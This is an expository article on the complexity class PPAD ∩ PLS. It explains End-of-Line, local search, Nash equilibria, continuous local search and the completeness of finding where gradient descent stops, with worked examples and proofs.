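# The complexity class PPAD ∩ PLS, from gradient descent to congestion games

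## What are PPAD and PLS?

PPAD ∩ PLS is a class of problems in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts computational problems by the time and memory they take to solve. It contains the problems that belong to both of two older classes, PPAD and PLS. Each problem asks for something that certainly exists, which can be proved both by obtaining it as a fixed point of a continuous function and by obtaining it as a place where a step-by-step search can improve no further. Gradient descent minimises a function by taking repeated small steps downhill, and the best-known problem in the class is to find a point where it stops.

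### Problems that always have a solution

In a search problem, the goal is to find an object, rather than to answer yes or no as in a decision problem. Formally, a search problem is a relation R between strings of bits. Given an instance w, the task is to find a string s such that (w, s) belongs to R, or report that no such s exists. The class FNP contains the search problems whose solutions have length at most polynomial in the length of w and can be checked in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), where the task is to find an assignment of values that makes a formula in true/false variables true, or report that none exists, as is the case for some formulas.

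Megiddo and Papadimitriou (1991), in *On total functions, existence theorems and computational complexity*, singled out the total search problems, which are the problems in FNP where every instance has at least one solution. TFNP is the class of these problems. It includes factoring, because every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Checking a proposed factor is quick, but finding one may not be. Nobody has shown that total problems are easy in general, and such a result would be startling. Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument and Other Inefficient Proofs*, pointed out that it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring and imply that P = NP ∩ co-NP. P is the class of decision problems with polynomial-time algorithms, NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short, quickly checkable proof, and co-NP is the class in which every "no" has one.

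Theorists compare search problems by means of reductions. A reduction from R to S consists of two polynomial-time maps. The map f turns an instance w of R into an instance f(w) of S, and the map g turns any solution of f(w) back into a solution of w:

(f(w), s) ∈ S ⟹ (w, g(w, s)) ∈ R.

A fast algorithm for S therefore yields a fast algorithm for R, since we can apply f, solve the resulting instance of S, and then apply g. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

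The usual way to argue that a problem has no fast algorithm is to prove it NP-hard, but a total problem cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which complexity theorists generally disbelieve. Roughgarden (2018) gives the proof in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*. Suppose that SAT reduced to some total problem S. The reduction would consist of two polynomial-time functions, f and g. The first would turn every formula φ into an instance f(φ) of S, and the second would turn any solution of f(φ) into a satisfying assignment of φ, or into the answer "no" if φ has none. If φ is unsatisfiable, f(φ) still has a solution s, because S is total. This s is a short proof that φ is unsatisfiable, since anyone can compute f(φ), check that s solves it, and run g to get "no". Every unsatisfiable formula would have such a proof, and since SAT is NP-complete, NP would equal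 co-NP.

A more modest aim would be to find a problem complete for TFNP itself. None is known, and Papadimitriou explained why there may be none. For NP, one can build a complete problem mechanically by letting the input include a checking program and a time limit. For TFNP, the program would also have to guarantee that every instance has a solution, and no algorithm can decide from a program's text whether that holds. Papadimitriou instead grouped total problems by the type of proof that shows their solutions exist. PPAD is one of the classes he defined this way. PLS had been defined a few years earlier and fitted the scheme.

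### End-of-Line and PPAD

The defining problem of PPAD is End-of-Line. An instance consists of two Boolean circuits (networks of and-, or- and not-gates), S for "successor" and P for "predecessor". Each maps the set [2ⁿ] = {1, …, 2ⁿ} to itself, and P(1) = 1 ≠ S(1). Together they describe a directed graph on 2ⁿ vertices, with an edge from u to a different vertex v exactly when S(u) = v and P(v) = u. No vertex has more than one edge in or more than one edge out, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated vertices. Vertex 1 is a known source, a vertex with an edge out and none in. The task is to find another end of a path:

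find v such that P(S(v)) ≠ v, or such that S(P(v)) ≠ v and v ≠ 1.

A vertex v also meets this condition if the two circuits contradict each other, with S(v) = w but P(w) ≠ v. The problem therefore remains total even when the circuits are inconsistent.

Here is an instance with n = 3, and so eight vertices.

| v | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(v) | 6 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
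| P(v) | 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The graph has a path 1 → 6 → 3, a second path 4 → 8, a cycle between 2 and 7, and the isolated vertex 5. The solutions are 3, 4 and 8. Vertices 3 and 8 are sinks, each with an edge in and none out. Vertex 3 satisfies the formula because P(S(3)) = P(3) = 6 ≠ 3. Vertex 4 is a source other than the known one, with S(P(4)) = S(4) = 8 ≠ 4.

With eight vertices, the table takes up no more space than a drawing of the graph, and the problem is trivial. The difficulty arises because the input contains only the circuits, not the table. A pair of circuits on n = 100 bits may have a few thousand gates and fit into a small file, while the graph they describe has 2¹⁰⁰ vertices, about 10³⁰. Finding the neighbours of any single vertex takes one run of each circuit. Walking along the path from vertex 1 must succeed eventually, but the path may pass through a large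 share of all vertices, and at a billion steps a second, 2¹⁰⁰ steps take about 40 trillion years. If the input listed the whole graph, the same walk would be a fast algorithm, because its running time would be proportional to the length of the list.

A solution exists because every path has two ends, which makes the total number of ends even. Vertex 1 is an end, so there must be another. Papadimitriou named PPAD ("polynomial parity argument in a directed graph") after this argument. The class contains the total search problems that reduce to End-of-Line.

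The solver may return any end. In the example, the walk from vertex 1 leads to 3, but 4 and 8, which lie on a path the walk never touches, are also valid answers. Papadimitriou proved that requiring the end of the path that starts at the known source would make the problem as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. The proof uses Charles Bennett's theorem that computations with polynomial memory can run reversibly, so that each state of the machine has at most one successor and one predecessor. The states then form the vertices of an End-of-Line graph, the initial state is the known source, and the other end of its path holds the result of the computation.

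### Fixed points and Nash equilibria

The parity argument also underlies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, every continuous function f from a cube (or any other convex, closed and bounded region) to itself has a point x with f(x) = x. The theorem can be proved using Sperner's lemma, which follows from the parity argument. Suppose a triangle is divided into small triangles, and all their corners are coloured 0, 1 or 2. If the three corners of the big triangle have different colours and each of its sides uses only the colours of its own two endpoints, then by Sperner's lemma some small triangle has all three colours.

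We can find a three-coloured triangle by walking through the small triangles. First, we add a strip of triangles along one side of the big triangle so that its boundary has only one 0–1 edge, meaning an edge with one end coloured 0 and the other 1. The walk enters through this edge. If the third corner of the triangle it enters has colour 2, the walk stops. Otherwise, the triangle has exactly one other 0–1 edge, and the walk continues through it. The walk never enters the same triangle twice, because no triangle has three 0–1 edges, and it can't leave the big triangle, because the boundary has no other 0–1 edge. It must therefore end at a three-coloured triangle. The small triangles are the vertices of an End-of-Line graph, whose edges join triangles that share a 0–1 edge and are directed so that colour 0 is always on the same side when we cross.

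To get from the lemma to Brouwer's theorem, colour each point according to the direction in which f moves it. In a tiny triangle with all three colours, f moves neighbouring points in conflicting directions, so if f does not change abruptly, it can hardly be moving them. Any corner of that triangle is therefore an approximate fixed point, which puts the problem of finding one in PPAD. Papadimitriou also proved the converse, that End-of-Line reduces to finding an approximate fixed point of a function on the three-dimensional cube, so this problem is PPAD-complete. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng later proved that the two-dimensional problem is PPAD-complete too, but in one dimension, as Roughgarden notes, binary search finds the point in polynomial time.

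A question about games prompted the definition of PPAD. A finite game has players, a finite set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A pure Nash equilibrium is a choice of one action per player such that no player gains by switching alone. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player draws an action independently from a probability distribution they have chosen, and no player can raise their expected payoff by changing their distribution alone. Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium but has a mixed one, in which both players choose each action with probability one third.

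John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium by constructing a continuous function whose fixed points are the equilibria. His proof places the search for an equilibrium in PPAD. Papadimitriou conjectured that the search is also as hard as any problem in PPAD, but this remained open for over a decade. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) proved it for three-player games. Its reduction reverses Nash's argument by turning a function on the cube into a game whose equilibria give approximate fixed points of the function. A player with two actions encodes a number between 0 and 1 as the probability of playing one of them, so three such players encode a point of the cube. Further players form small "gadget" games whose equilibria carry out arithmetic and comparisons on these numbers, and together the gadgets compute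 the function at the encoded point. The payoffs leave the three original players at equilibrium only if the function maps their point to itself, up to a small error. The last step converts this many-player game into a three-player game.

With three or more players, all equilibria of a game may involve irrational numbers, which cannot be written exactly in a finite output, so the problem is to find an approximate equilibrium. Two-player games with rational payoffs always have a rational equilibrium. This made them look easier, and several researchers conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm existed. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete as well. The problem remains PPAD-complete even when the permitted error is n⁻ᶜ, for any constant c > 0. However, linear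 programming can find an equilibrium in polynomial time if a two-player game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

### Local search and PLS

PLS, short for "polynomial local search", has a more practical origin. In *How Easy Is Local Search?*, Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988) wanted to explain the behaviour of some popular heuristics for hard optimisation problems. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, a simple heuristic keeps replacing two links of the tour with two others as long as this shortens the trip. The more successful Lin–Kernighan heuristic strings many such exchanges together. Graph partitioning asks for a split of a weighted graph into equal halves with as little weight as possible on the edges between them. The Kernighan–Lin heuristic for this problem similarly swaps pairs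 of vertices in sequence, accepting early losses for later gains.

All of these stop at a local optimum, a solution that none of the permitted changes improves. In the published experiments, their running times grew like low-degree polynomials, but no one had proved that they always would. For the two-link exchange, some contrived instances even had exponentially long runs of improvements.

Another motive for studying local search was a problem from Donald Knuth for which a local optimum is enough. Given a matrix A with m rows and more than m columns, choose m columns that form an invertible matrix B such that no entry of B⁻¹A exceeds 1 in absolute value. Choosing the columns whose determinant has the largest absolute value would solve the problem, but finding them is NP-hard. By Cramer's rule, it is enough to find a B whose determinant doesn't grow in absolute value when any one of its columns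 is swapped for another column of A.

The definition of PLS in Johnson and colleagues requires three polynomial-time algorithms: one that produces some starting solution, one that computes the cost of a solution, and one that either finds a better neighbour or reports that there is none. They showed that a PLS problem, too, can be NP-hard only if NP = co-NP. Later work mostly uses a more compact formulation, which Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, state as the problem LocalOpt. An instance consists of two Boolean circuits S and V, each mapping [2ⁿ] to itself. V(v) is the cost of node v, and S(v) is the candidate for an improvement on it. The task is to

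find v such that V(S(v)) ≥ V(v).

PLS contains the total search problems that reduce to LocalOpt. A solution always exists, since no move from a node of lowest cost can lower the cost. In graph terms, the directed graph with an edge from v to S(v) whenever the cost falls has no cycles, and every finite directed graph without cycles has a sink. The obvious algorithm is to keep moving from v to S(v) while the cost falls, which again may take exponentially many steps. It is fast if the costs take only polynomially many different values, because each step lowers the cost.

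An instance with eight nodes:

| v | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(v) | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| S(v) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

A search from node 1 moves to node 2 and then stops at node 4, which has cost 3. A search from node 3 passes through nodes 5 and 6 and stops at node 8, which has the lowest cost. Node 7 is also a solution, because its candidate, node 6, has a higher cost. So nodes 4, 7 and 8 are all correct answers, wherever the search starts.

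As with End-of-Line, a PLS problem can become much harder if we require a particular solution instead of accepting any solution. Johnson and colleagues constructed a PLS problem for which it is NP-hard to find the local optimum that the standard search reaches. Take a formula with n variables and read each assignment as a number s from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Let s − 1 be the only neighbour of s, and let 0 have no neighbour. An assignment that satisfies the formula has cost 0, and any other has cost s. A search that starts from 2ⁿ − 1 moves down until it reaches a satisfying assignment or 0. If assignment 0 does not satisfy the formula, the search reaches it only when no assignment does, so predicting where the search stops would solve SAT. Finding any local optimum is trivial, though, because 0 is always one.

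Linear programming, a problem of practical importance, shows the same gap. The simplex method is a local search over the corners of a polyhedron, and many versions of it take exponentially many steps on certain inputs. The ellipsoid method finds an optimal corner in polynomial time without visiting any others. Proving that one search path is long therefore doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Showing hardness requires a completeness proof. Johnson and colleagues proved that finding a local optimum for the Kernighan–Lin heuristic is PLS-complete. Local Max-Cut is also PLS-complete, and *Introduction to Algorithmic Game Theory* (Panageas, Reiber and Gila, 2021) uses it as its introductory example. The task is to divide the vertices of a weighted graph into two sets so that moving any single vertex to the other set does not increase the total weight of the edges between them.

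For building reductions out of PLS it helps to have a complete problem with even less structure than LocalOpt. Iter has a single circuit C, which maps [2ⁿ] to itself with C(1) > 1. The nodes lie on a line in increasing order, and the task is to

find v such that C(v) < v, or such that C(v) > v and C(C(v)) = C(v).

The task is to find a node that C sends to the left, or a node that C sends to the right onto a fixed point. A solution always exists, because applying C repeatedly from node 1 either reaches a node that C sends left or moves right until it hits a fixed point, in which case the node just before the fixed point is a solution. The fixed point itself doesn't count as a solution because it would be trivial to find, since node 2ⁿ is fixed unless C sends it left.

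For example, let n = 3 and let C send 1 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 7, 5 to 6 and 6 to 8, with 2, 7 and 8 fixed. The solutions are 4 and 6. Of these, the sequence from node 1 reaches only 4.

Fearnley and colleagues credit Tsuyoshi Morioka with proving in 2001 that Iter is PLS-complete. The proof that Iter belongs to PLS is easy and illustrates the two maps of a reduction. Suppose for simplicity that C sends no node to the left. The map f builds a LocalOpt instance in which a node v that moves right gets S(v) = C(v) and cost 2ⁿ − v, so that moving right lowers the cost. A fixed point gets the highest cost, 2ⁿ, and S sends it back to node 1, which has a lower cost, so no fixed point can be a local optimum. A node that moves right is a local optimum exactly when C sends it to a fixed point, which is the condition for solving Iter. The map g therefore returns v unchanged. In the example, nodes 1 to 8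 have costs 7, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 8 and 8, and the only local optima are 4 and 6.

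## What does it mean for a problem to lie in both classes?

PPAD ∩ PLS contains the total search problems that reduce to both End-of-Line and LocalOpt. The two reductions can be unrelated. The reduction to End-of-Line guarantees a solution because a path has a second end, while the reduction to LocalOpt guarantees one because a cost cannot fall forever.

Contraction maps are a simple example. A function f from the cube to itself is a contraction if some constant c < 1 satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c·|x − y| for all points x and y. Suppose we want a point that f moves by at most δ. A contraction is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees such a point, and the problem is in PPAD. We can also search for the point locally by moving repeatedly from x to f(x). Each step multiplies the distance |f(x) − x| by at most c, because |f(f(x)) − f(x)| ≤ c·|f(x) − x|. On a fine enough grid, this is an ordinary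 local search that minimizes the distance, so the problem is also in PLS. The search is fast if c is 1/2, say, but it can take exponentially many steps if c is exponentially close to 1.

### Why members are unlikely to be complete for PPAD or PLS

If R reduces to S and S reduces to T, then R reduces to T, because we can translate an instance of R into one of S and then into one of T, and translate any solution back in the opposite order. If some problem in PPAD ∩ PLS were PPAD-complete, every problem in PPAD would reduce to it. Since it lies in PLS, it reduces to LocalOpt, so every problem in PPAD would too, and PPAD would be a subset of PLS. For instance, if finding the fixed point of a contraction map were as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, then finding a Nash equilibrium would reduce to LocalOpt. By the same argument, if a problem in the intersection were PLS-complete, PLS would be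 a subset of PPAD.

Few researchers expect either class to contain the other, but nobody can yet rule it out. A proof that either containment fails would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, every problem in TFNP has a polynomial-time algorithm and the two classes coincide. Theorists therefore compare the classes in the black-box setting, where an algorithm cannot see an instance's circuits and can only query their values at inputs of its choice. An oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers each query in one step, supplies the values.

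Beame, Cook and colleagues developed this method for Papadimitriou's classes in *The Relative Complexity of NP Search Problems* (1997). It relies on a theorem that one black-box problem reduces to another exactly when the class built on the first is contained in the class built on the second relative to every oracle. "Relative to an oracle" means that all the algorithms involved may consult that oracle. Proving that no black-box reduction exists therefore shows that some oracle separates the two classes, and such proofs need no unproven assumptions.

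This work compared PPAD only with related classes such as PPA, based on the parity argument for undirected graphs, and PPP, based on the pigeonhole principle, although Fearnley and colleagues credit it with separating PPAD from PLS. In *Relativized NP search problems and propositional proof systems* (2003), Buresh-Oppenheim and Morioka trace the first separation of PPAD from PLS to Morioka's 2001 result that the PPAD problem has no black-box reduction to Iter. They generalised this result to every existence principle that does not use an ordering and fails in some infinite structure. The principle behind End-of-Line is of this kind, because it fails on the infinite path 1 → 2 → 3 → …, which has only one end.

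For the opposite direction, Buresh-Oppenheim and Morioka used a method from proof complexity, the study of how large proofs have to be. We can express the false statement "this instance has no solution" as a list of polynomial equations q₁ = 0, …, qₘ = 0. A Nullstellensatz refutation consists of polynomials r₁, …, rₘ such that

r₁q₁ + … + rₘqₘ = 1.

This proves that the equations have no common solution, since the left side would be 0 at any such solution. The degree of the refutation is the largest degree among the products rᵢqᵢ.

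End-of-Line has a refutation of very low degree. Let x_uv be 1 if there is an edge from u to v, and 0 otherwise. If the instance had no solution, the number of edges out minus the number of edges in would be 1 at vertex 1 and 0 at every other vertex. Adding these equations is enough to reach the contradiction 0 = 1, because each x_uv occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For Iter, earlier work in proof complexity showed that every refutation has degree at least proportional to the number of nodes, 2ⁿ. Buresh-Oppenheim and Morioka proved that a black-box reduction from Iter to End-of-Line would yield a refutation for Iter of degree only polynomial in n. So no such reduction exists, and relative to some oracle PLS is not contained in PPAD. The same argument shows that it is not even contained in the larger class PPA.

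These results concern reductions that solve a single instance of the second problem. In *Propositional Proofs and Reductions between NP Search Problems*, Buss and Johnson (2012) extended the connection with proofs to algorithms that may solve many instances one after another, using earlier answers to choose the next.

An oracle separation rules out every reduction that works by running the circuits of an instance without examining their gates. The reduction from Iter to LocalOpt described above is of this type, since it only evaluates C. But a reduction that exploits the structure of the circuits could still exist. *Total Search Problems in ZPP* (Fleming, Grosser and colleagues, 2025) constructs problems in the black-box setting that a randomised algorithm solves in polynomial time but that lie outside both PLS and PPP, and hence outside PPAD. When the circuits are visible, however, a standard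 assumption about circuit size implies that every total problem with a fast randomised algorithm also has a fast deterministic one, and so lies in all of these classes. The separations of PPAD and PLS are therefore good evidence that the usual kind of reduction will not connect them, and weaker evidence that the classes are incomparable.

### A complete problem made from two others

An intersection of two classes need not have complete problems. NP ∩ co-NP probably has none. For PPAD ∩ PLS, however, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *Continuous Local Search* (2011), found an easy way to build one. For any total search problems A and B, they defined the problem Either-Solution(A, B):

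given a pair (I_A, I_B), where I_A is an instance of A and I_B is one of B, solve at least one of the two.

The solver chooses which instance to solve and includes that choice in the answer. For example, if A is End-of-Line and B is Iter, we could pair the eight-vertex graph above, whose solutions are 3, 4 and 8, with the eight-node line, whose solutions are 4 and 6. Either "vertex 8 of the graph" or "node 6 of the line" would then be a correct answer.

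**Theorem.** Either-Solution(A, B) is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS whenever A is complete for PPAD and B for PLS.

Either-Solution(A, B) lies in both PPAD and PLS. It is a total search problem, since I_A and I_B both have solutions and we can check a solution of either in polynomial time. Mapping the pair (I_A, I_B) to I_A reduces it to A, because any solution of I_A is also a solution of the pair. As A is in PPAD, so is Either-Solution(A, B). Mapping the pair to I_B instead reduces the problem to B, which is in PLS, so Either-Solution(A, B) is in PLS too.

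*Hardness.* Let C be any problem in PPAD ∩ PLS. As C is in PPAD and A is PPAD-complete, there is a reduction (f_A, g_A) from C to A. As C is in PLS and B is PLS-complete, there is also a reduction (f_B, g_B) from C to B. Send an instance w of C through both, to obtain the pair

(f_A(w), f_B(w)).

A solution s of this pair solves one of its two halves. If it solves f_A(w), then g_A(w, s) is a solution of w. If it solves f_B(w), then g_B(w, s) is a solution of w. All four maps run in polynomial time, so C reduces to Either-Solution(A, B). ∎

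The hardness argument works because both halves of the pair encode the same instance w, so a solution to either half gives a solution to w. For a problem in PPAD that is not in PLS, the map f_B would not exist.

In general, though, the two halves can be unrelated. Given any game and any instance of Local Max-Cut, a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD ∩ PLS would therefore find either an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game or a locally optimal cut of the graph. We could not choose which, and if one problem was easy, the algorithm might always solve that one. But it would have to solve at least one of them even when both were hard. Fearnley and colleagues see this as a reason to think the class contains hard problems, since researchers have long tried and failed to find fast algorithms for PPAD-complete and PLS-complete problems.

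### Continuous local search

Either-Solution is a complete problem for the class, but no one would want to solve it for its own sake. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou looked for a more natural problem by restating both classes in terms of functions on the cube [0,1]³. In these terms, the PPAD problem is to find an approximate fixed point of a continuous function f. For PLS, they defined Real Localopt, which has a function g, not necessarily continuous, that maps the cube to itself, and a continuous potential p that assigns each point a number. The task is to find a point x where moving to g(x) lowers p by at most ε.

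The proof that Real Localopt is PLS-complete places the nodes of a LocalOpt instance at equal distances along one axis of the cube. Between neighbouring nodes, the potential changes linearly from one node's cost to the other's. A point between two nodes moves wherever the lower-cost node moves. Its potential is at least as high as that node's, so it can be a solution only if that node is one. The moves jump from one interval to the next, so the move function g is discontinuous.

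In these terms, the combined problem has three functions, and the solver must find either an approximate fixed point of f or a point where g makes no progress on p. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found this awkward because f and g are unrelated. They asked what happens if f and g are the same function, which is continuous and is also driven downhill by a continuous potential. The result is the problem Continuous-Localopt. An instance consists of g: [0,1]³ → [0,1]³, p: [0,1]³ → [0,1], a precision ε > 0 and a constant L > 0, and the task is to

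find x such that p(g(x)) ≥ p(x) − ε.

The class CLS, for "continuous local search", contains the total search problems that reduce to Continuous-Localopt.

A one-dimensional example has p(x) = x², g(x) = x/2 and ε = 0.03. A step from x lowers the potential by x² − x²/4 = ¾x², which is at most 0.03 when x is at most 0.2. Every point from 0 to 0.2 is therefore a solution, although only 0 is a true minimum.

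The constant L limits how abruptly g and p may change. A function h is L-Lipschitz if ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all x and y, and an instance of Continuous-Localopt comes with the claim that both g and p are L-Lipschitz. Because of the condition on p, we can round points to a fine grid without changing their potential much, which turns the problem into an instance of LocalOpt and puts CLS in PLS. The condition on g puts CLS in PPAD. By Brouwer's theorem g has a fixed point, and finding an approximate one, with ‖g(x) − x‖ < ε/L, is a problem in PPAD. The potentials of x and g(x) then differ by at most L · ε/L = ε, so x solves the instance.

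No one knows a fast way to check from a circuit that the function it computes is L-Lipschitz. If the claim is false, the arguments above break down. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou therefore also accept a violation as a solution, which here means two points x and y where

|p(x) − p(y)| > L·‖x − y‖ or ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ > L·‖x − y‖.

If the fixed-point argument fails for some x because p changes too quickly, then x and g(x) are such a pair. Every input therefore has a solution, including inputs whose claimed properties are false.

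The original definition had a flaw that went unnoticed for years. It represents g and p by arithmetic circuits, whose gates add, subtract, multiply, compare or take the maximum or minimum of two numbers. A chain of n multiplication gates, each squaring the previous gate's output, raises its input to the power 2ⁿ. If the input is 2 and n = 100, the result has about 10³⁰ binary digits, far too many to write down. The usual method therefore can't evaluate such circuits in polynomial time. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2020) acknowledged in a corrigendum to *Continuous Local Search* that the problems they had defined were not even known to be in FNP.

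Their repair adds a number K to the problem instance, together with the claim that on any circuit input x, no gate produces a fraction whose numerator or denominator has more than K times as many bits as x. A point where this claim fails counts as another type of violation. Fearnley and colleagues instead restrict the circuits. A circuit of size s may have at most log s gates that multiply two non-constant values on any path to an output. Repeated squaring can then raise a value only to a power of about s. Inspecting the wiring is enough to check the restriction, so no extra violation is needed.

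### Seven candidates and a conjecture

Researchers defined CLS because they had placed a collection of problems in both PPAD and PLS but could neither solve them in polynomial time nor prove them complete for any class. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed that seven such problems belong to CLS.

| Problem | Task |
|---|---|
| Contraction map | Find a point that a contraction moves by at most δ |
| P-matrix linear complementarity | Given a vector q and a matrix M whose principal minors are all positive, find x, y ≥ 0 with y = Mx + q and xᵀy = 0 |
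| KKT point of a polynomial | Find a point in a cube where the gradient is nearly zero or only the boundary blocks further improvement |
| Simple stochastic game | Give each node of a graph the minimum, maximum or average of its two successors' values, depending on its label, with the values of two end nodes fixed at 0 and 1 |
| Network coordination game | Find a mixed equilibrium when each edge of a graph is a two-player game with equal payoffs |
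| Congestion game | Find a mixed equilibrium when players choose sets of resources whose costs depend on how many use them |
| Implicit congestion game | The same, when the sets are the paths between two points of a network |

A principal minor is the determinant of the submatrix that remains after deleting some rows and the columns with the same numbers.

To place a problem in CLS, one has to find a suitable g and p. For a contraction f, take g = f, p(x) = |f(x) − x| and ε = (1 − c)δ. Any solution x of Continuous-Localopt then satisfies

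p(x) − (1 − c)δ ≤ p(f(x)) ≤ c·p(x),

and therefore p(x) ≤ δ, which is what we wanted. If the second inequality fails, x and f(x) are two points that prove f is not a contraction. For the polynomial problem, the polynomial itself serves as the potential, and g takes a small step along its gradient. Simple stochastic games reduce to contraction maps, and the other three games reduce to the polynomial problem or a variant of it.

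Daskalakis and Papadimitriou considered the first three problems in the table the leading candidates for CLS-completeness. They also conjectured that CLS is strictly smaller than PPAD ∩ PLS. This was plausible because Continuous-Localopt requires a single function to satisfy both existence arguments, while Either-Solution lets each argument apply to a separate instance. If the conjecture had been true, none of the seven problems could have been complete for the intersection. Most researchers believed the conjecture until Fearnley and colleagues disproved it in 2020 by proving that CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS.

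### Banach and Metametric Contraction

The first complete problems for CLS, apart from the one that defines it, came from generalising contraction maps. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point under any reasonable measure of distance. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had studied contractions with the distance function fixed in advance, and in 2017 two groups independently made that function part of the input.

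*CLS* (Fearnley, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) defines Metametric Contraction. Its input contains a function f and a meta-metric d, which obeys the usual rules for a distance except that the distance from a point to itself may be greater than zero. The task is to find a point x with d(f(x), x) ≤ ε, or a violation, such as two points that f does not bring closer together by the claimed factor c.

The proof that this is CLS-hard is surprisingly short. Take an instance of Continuous-Localopt with ε < 1, leave g as it is, and define

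d(x, y) = p(x) + p(y) + 1.

This is a meta-metric. It is positive and symmetric, and a detour through a third point z only adds 2p(z) + 1 to the distance. Set c = 1 − ε/4. No point can satisfy d(g(x), x) ≤ ε, because all distances are at least 1. If g and p keep to their Lipschitz constants, the only remaining solutions are pairs x, y with d(g(x), g(y)) > c·d(x, y). As p never exceeds 1, d(x, y) is at most 3, so

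p(g(x)) + p(g(y)) + 1 > (1 − ε/4)(p(x) + p(y) + 1) ≥ p(x) + p(y) + 1 − 3ε/4.

The two steps together lower the potential by less than 3ε/4, so at least one of them lowers it by less than ε, and that step's starting point solves the original instance.

In these hard instances, g is never a contraction, and the solver's only task is to find points where g violates the contraction condition. A problem based on Banach's theorem must accept such violations, or something like them, as solutions, because a true contraction has only one fixed point, while problems in CLS can have many unrelated solutions.

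Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2017), in *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness*, proved the stronger result that the problem remains CLS-complete when d is a true metric, where every point has distance zero from itself. They called this version Banach. Their proof builds on a converse to Banach's theorem, which says roughly that if repeatedly applying a function always leads to the same fixed point, then the function is a contraction in some metric. They made this converse constructive, so that a reduction can compute the metric.

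Both problems look more natural than Either-Solution, but their inputs still contain circuits for both the function and the distance. A reduction can encode an arbitrary potential in the circuit for d, as the formula p(x) + p(y) + 1 does. This is impossible with a fixed distance, so neither result settled whether the original contraction problem is complete. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, object more generally to calling a problem natural if its input is a circuit. They argue that someone designing an algorithm for such a problem would usually treat the function as a black box and count queries. A congestion game or a P-matrix, by contrast, is a list of numbers. By their standard, the gradient descent problem that Fearnley and colleagues used to disprove the conjecture is not natural either, because its function is also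 given as a circuit.

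## Why is finding where gradient descent stops complete for the class?

Gradient descent minimises a function f by moving repeatedly from the current point x to x − η∇f(x). The gradient ∇f(x), the vector of partial derivatives of f at x, points in the direction in which f rises fastest, so each step decreases f if the step size η > 0 is small enough. In 2020 Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding a point where this process stops is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS on a bounded domain, even if that domain is the unit square. Their paper won a best paper award at STOC 2021, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and the blog Computational Complexity later included the result in its *Favorite Theorems* (2024).

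Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, at a saddle point, or at a maximum if it starts there. Finding a local minimum would be more useful, but Murty and Kabadi showed in 1987 that even deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is co-NP-hard. Stopping points are easy to check, and on a bounded domain one always exists, because every local minimum is a stopping point.

### Three definitions of stopping

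The domain D is a bounded region described by linear inequalities Ax ≤ b. Since a step may lead out of D, projected gradient descent replaces the new point by the closest point of D. If Π_D(z) denotes the point of D closest to z, the step from x leads to

x′ = Π_D(x − η∇f(x)).

An instance contains A, b, η, a precision ε > 0, arithmetic circuits for f and ∇f, and a supposed Lipschitz constant L for both functions. GD-Local-Search asks for a point x in D from which the next step lowers f by at most ε:

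f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε.

GD-Fixpoint asks for a point x in D that the next step moves by at most ε:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

The KKT problem, named after William Karush, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, has no step size. It asks for an ε-KKT point, which is a point x in D for which some vector μ ≥ 0 satisfies

‖∇f(x) + Aᵀμ‖ ≤ ε and ⟨μ, Ax − b⟩ = 0.

Each entry of μ corresponds to one of the inequalities that describe D. The second condition requires this entry to be 0 unless that inequality holds with equality at x. In the interior of D, an ε-KKT point is therefore a point where the gradient has length at most ε. On the boundary, μ can cancel a gradient whose downhill direction leads straight out of D. Given x, we can find the best μ in polynomial time by convex quadratic programming, so solutions are easy to check.

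Like Continuous-Localopt, all three problems also accept violations of the Lipschitz conditions as solutions. A further type of violation shows that the two circuits do not match. It is a pair x, y with

|f(y) − f(x) − ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩| > (L/2)‖y − x‖²,

which Taylor's theorem rules out if ∇f really is the gradient of f and is L-Lipschitz.

The three definitions accept different points for the same ε. The earlier example, with potential x² and a move from x to x/2, is gradient descent on x² with step size 1/4. On the interval from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.03, GD-Local-Search accepts every x up to 0.2, GD-Fixpoint every x up to 0.06, and KKT every x up to 0.015. Fearnley and colleagues still proved the three problems equally hard by reducing each to the next in a cycle, adjusting ε along the way.

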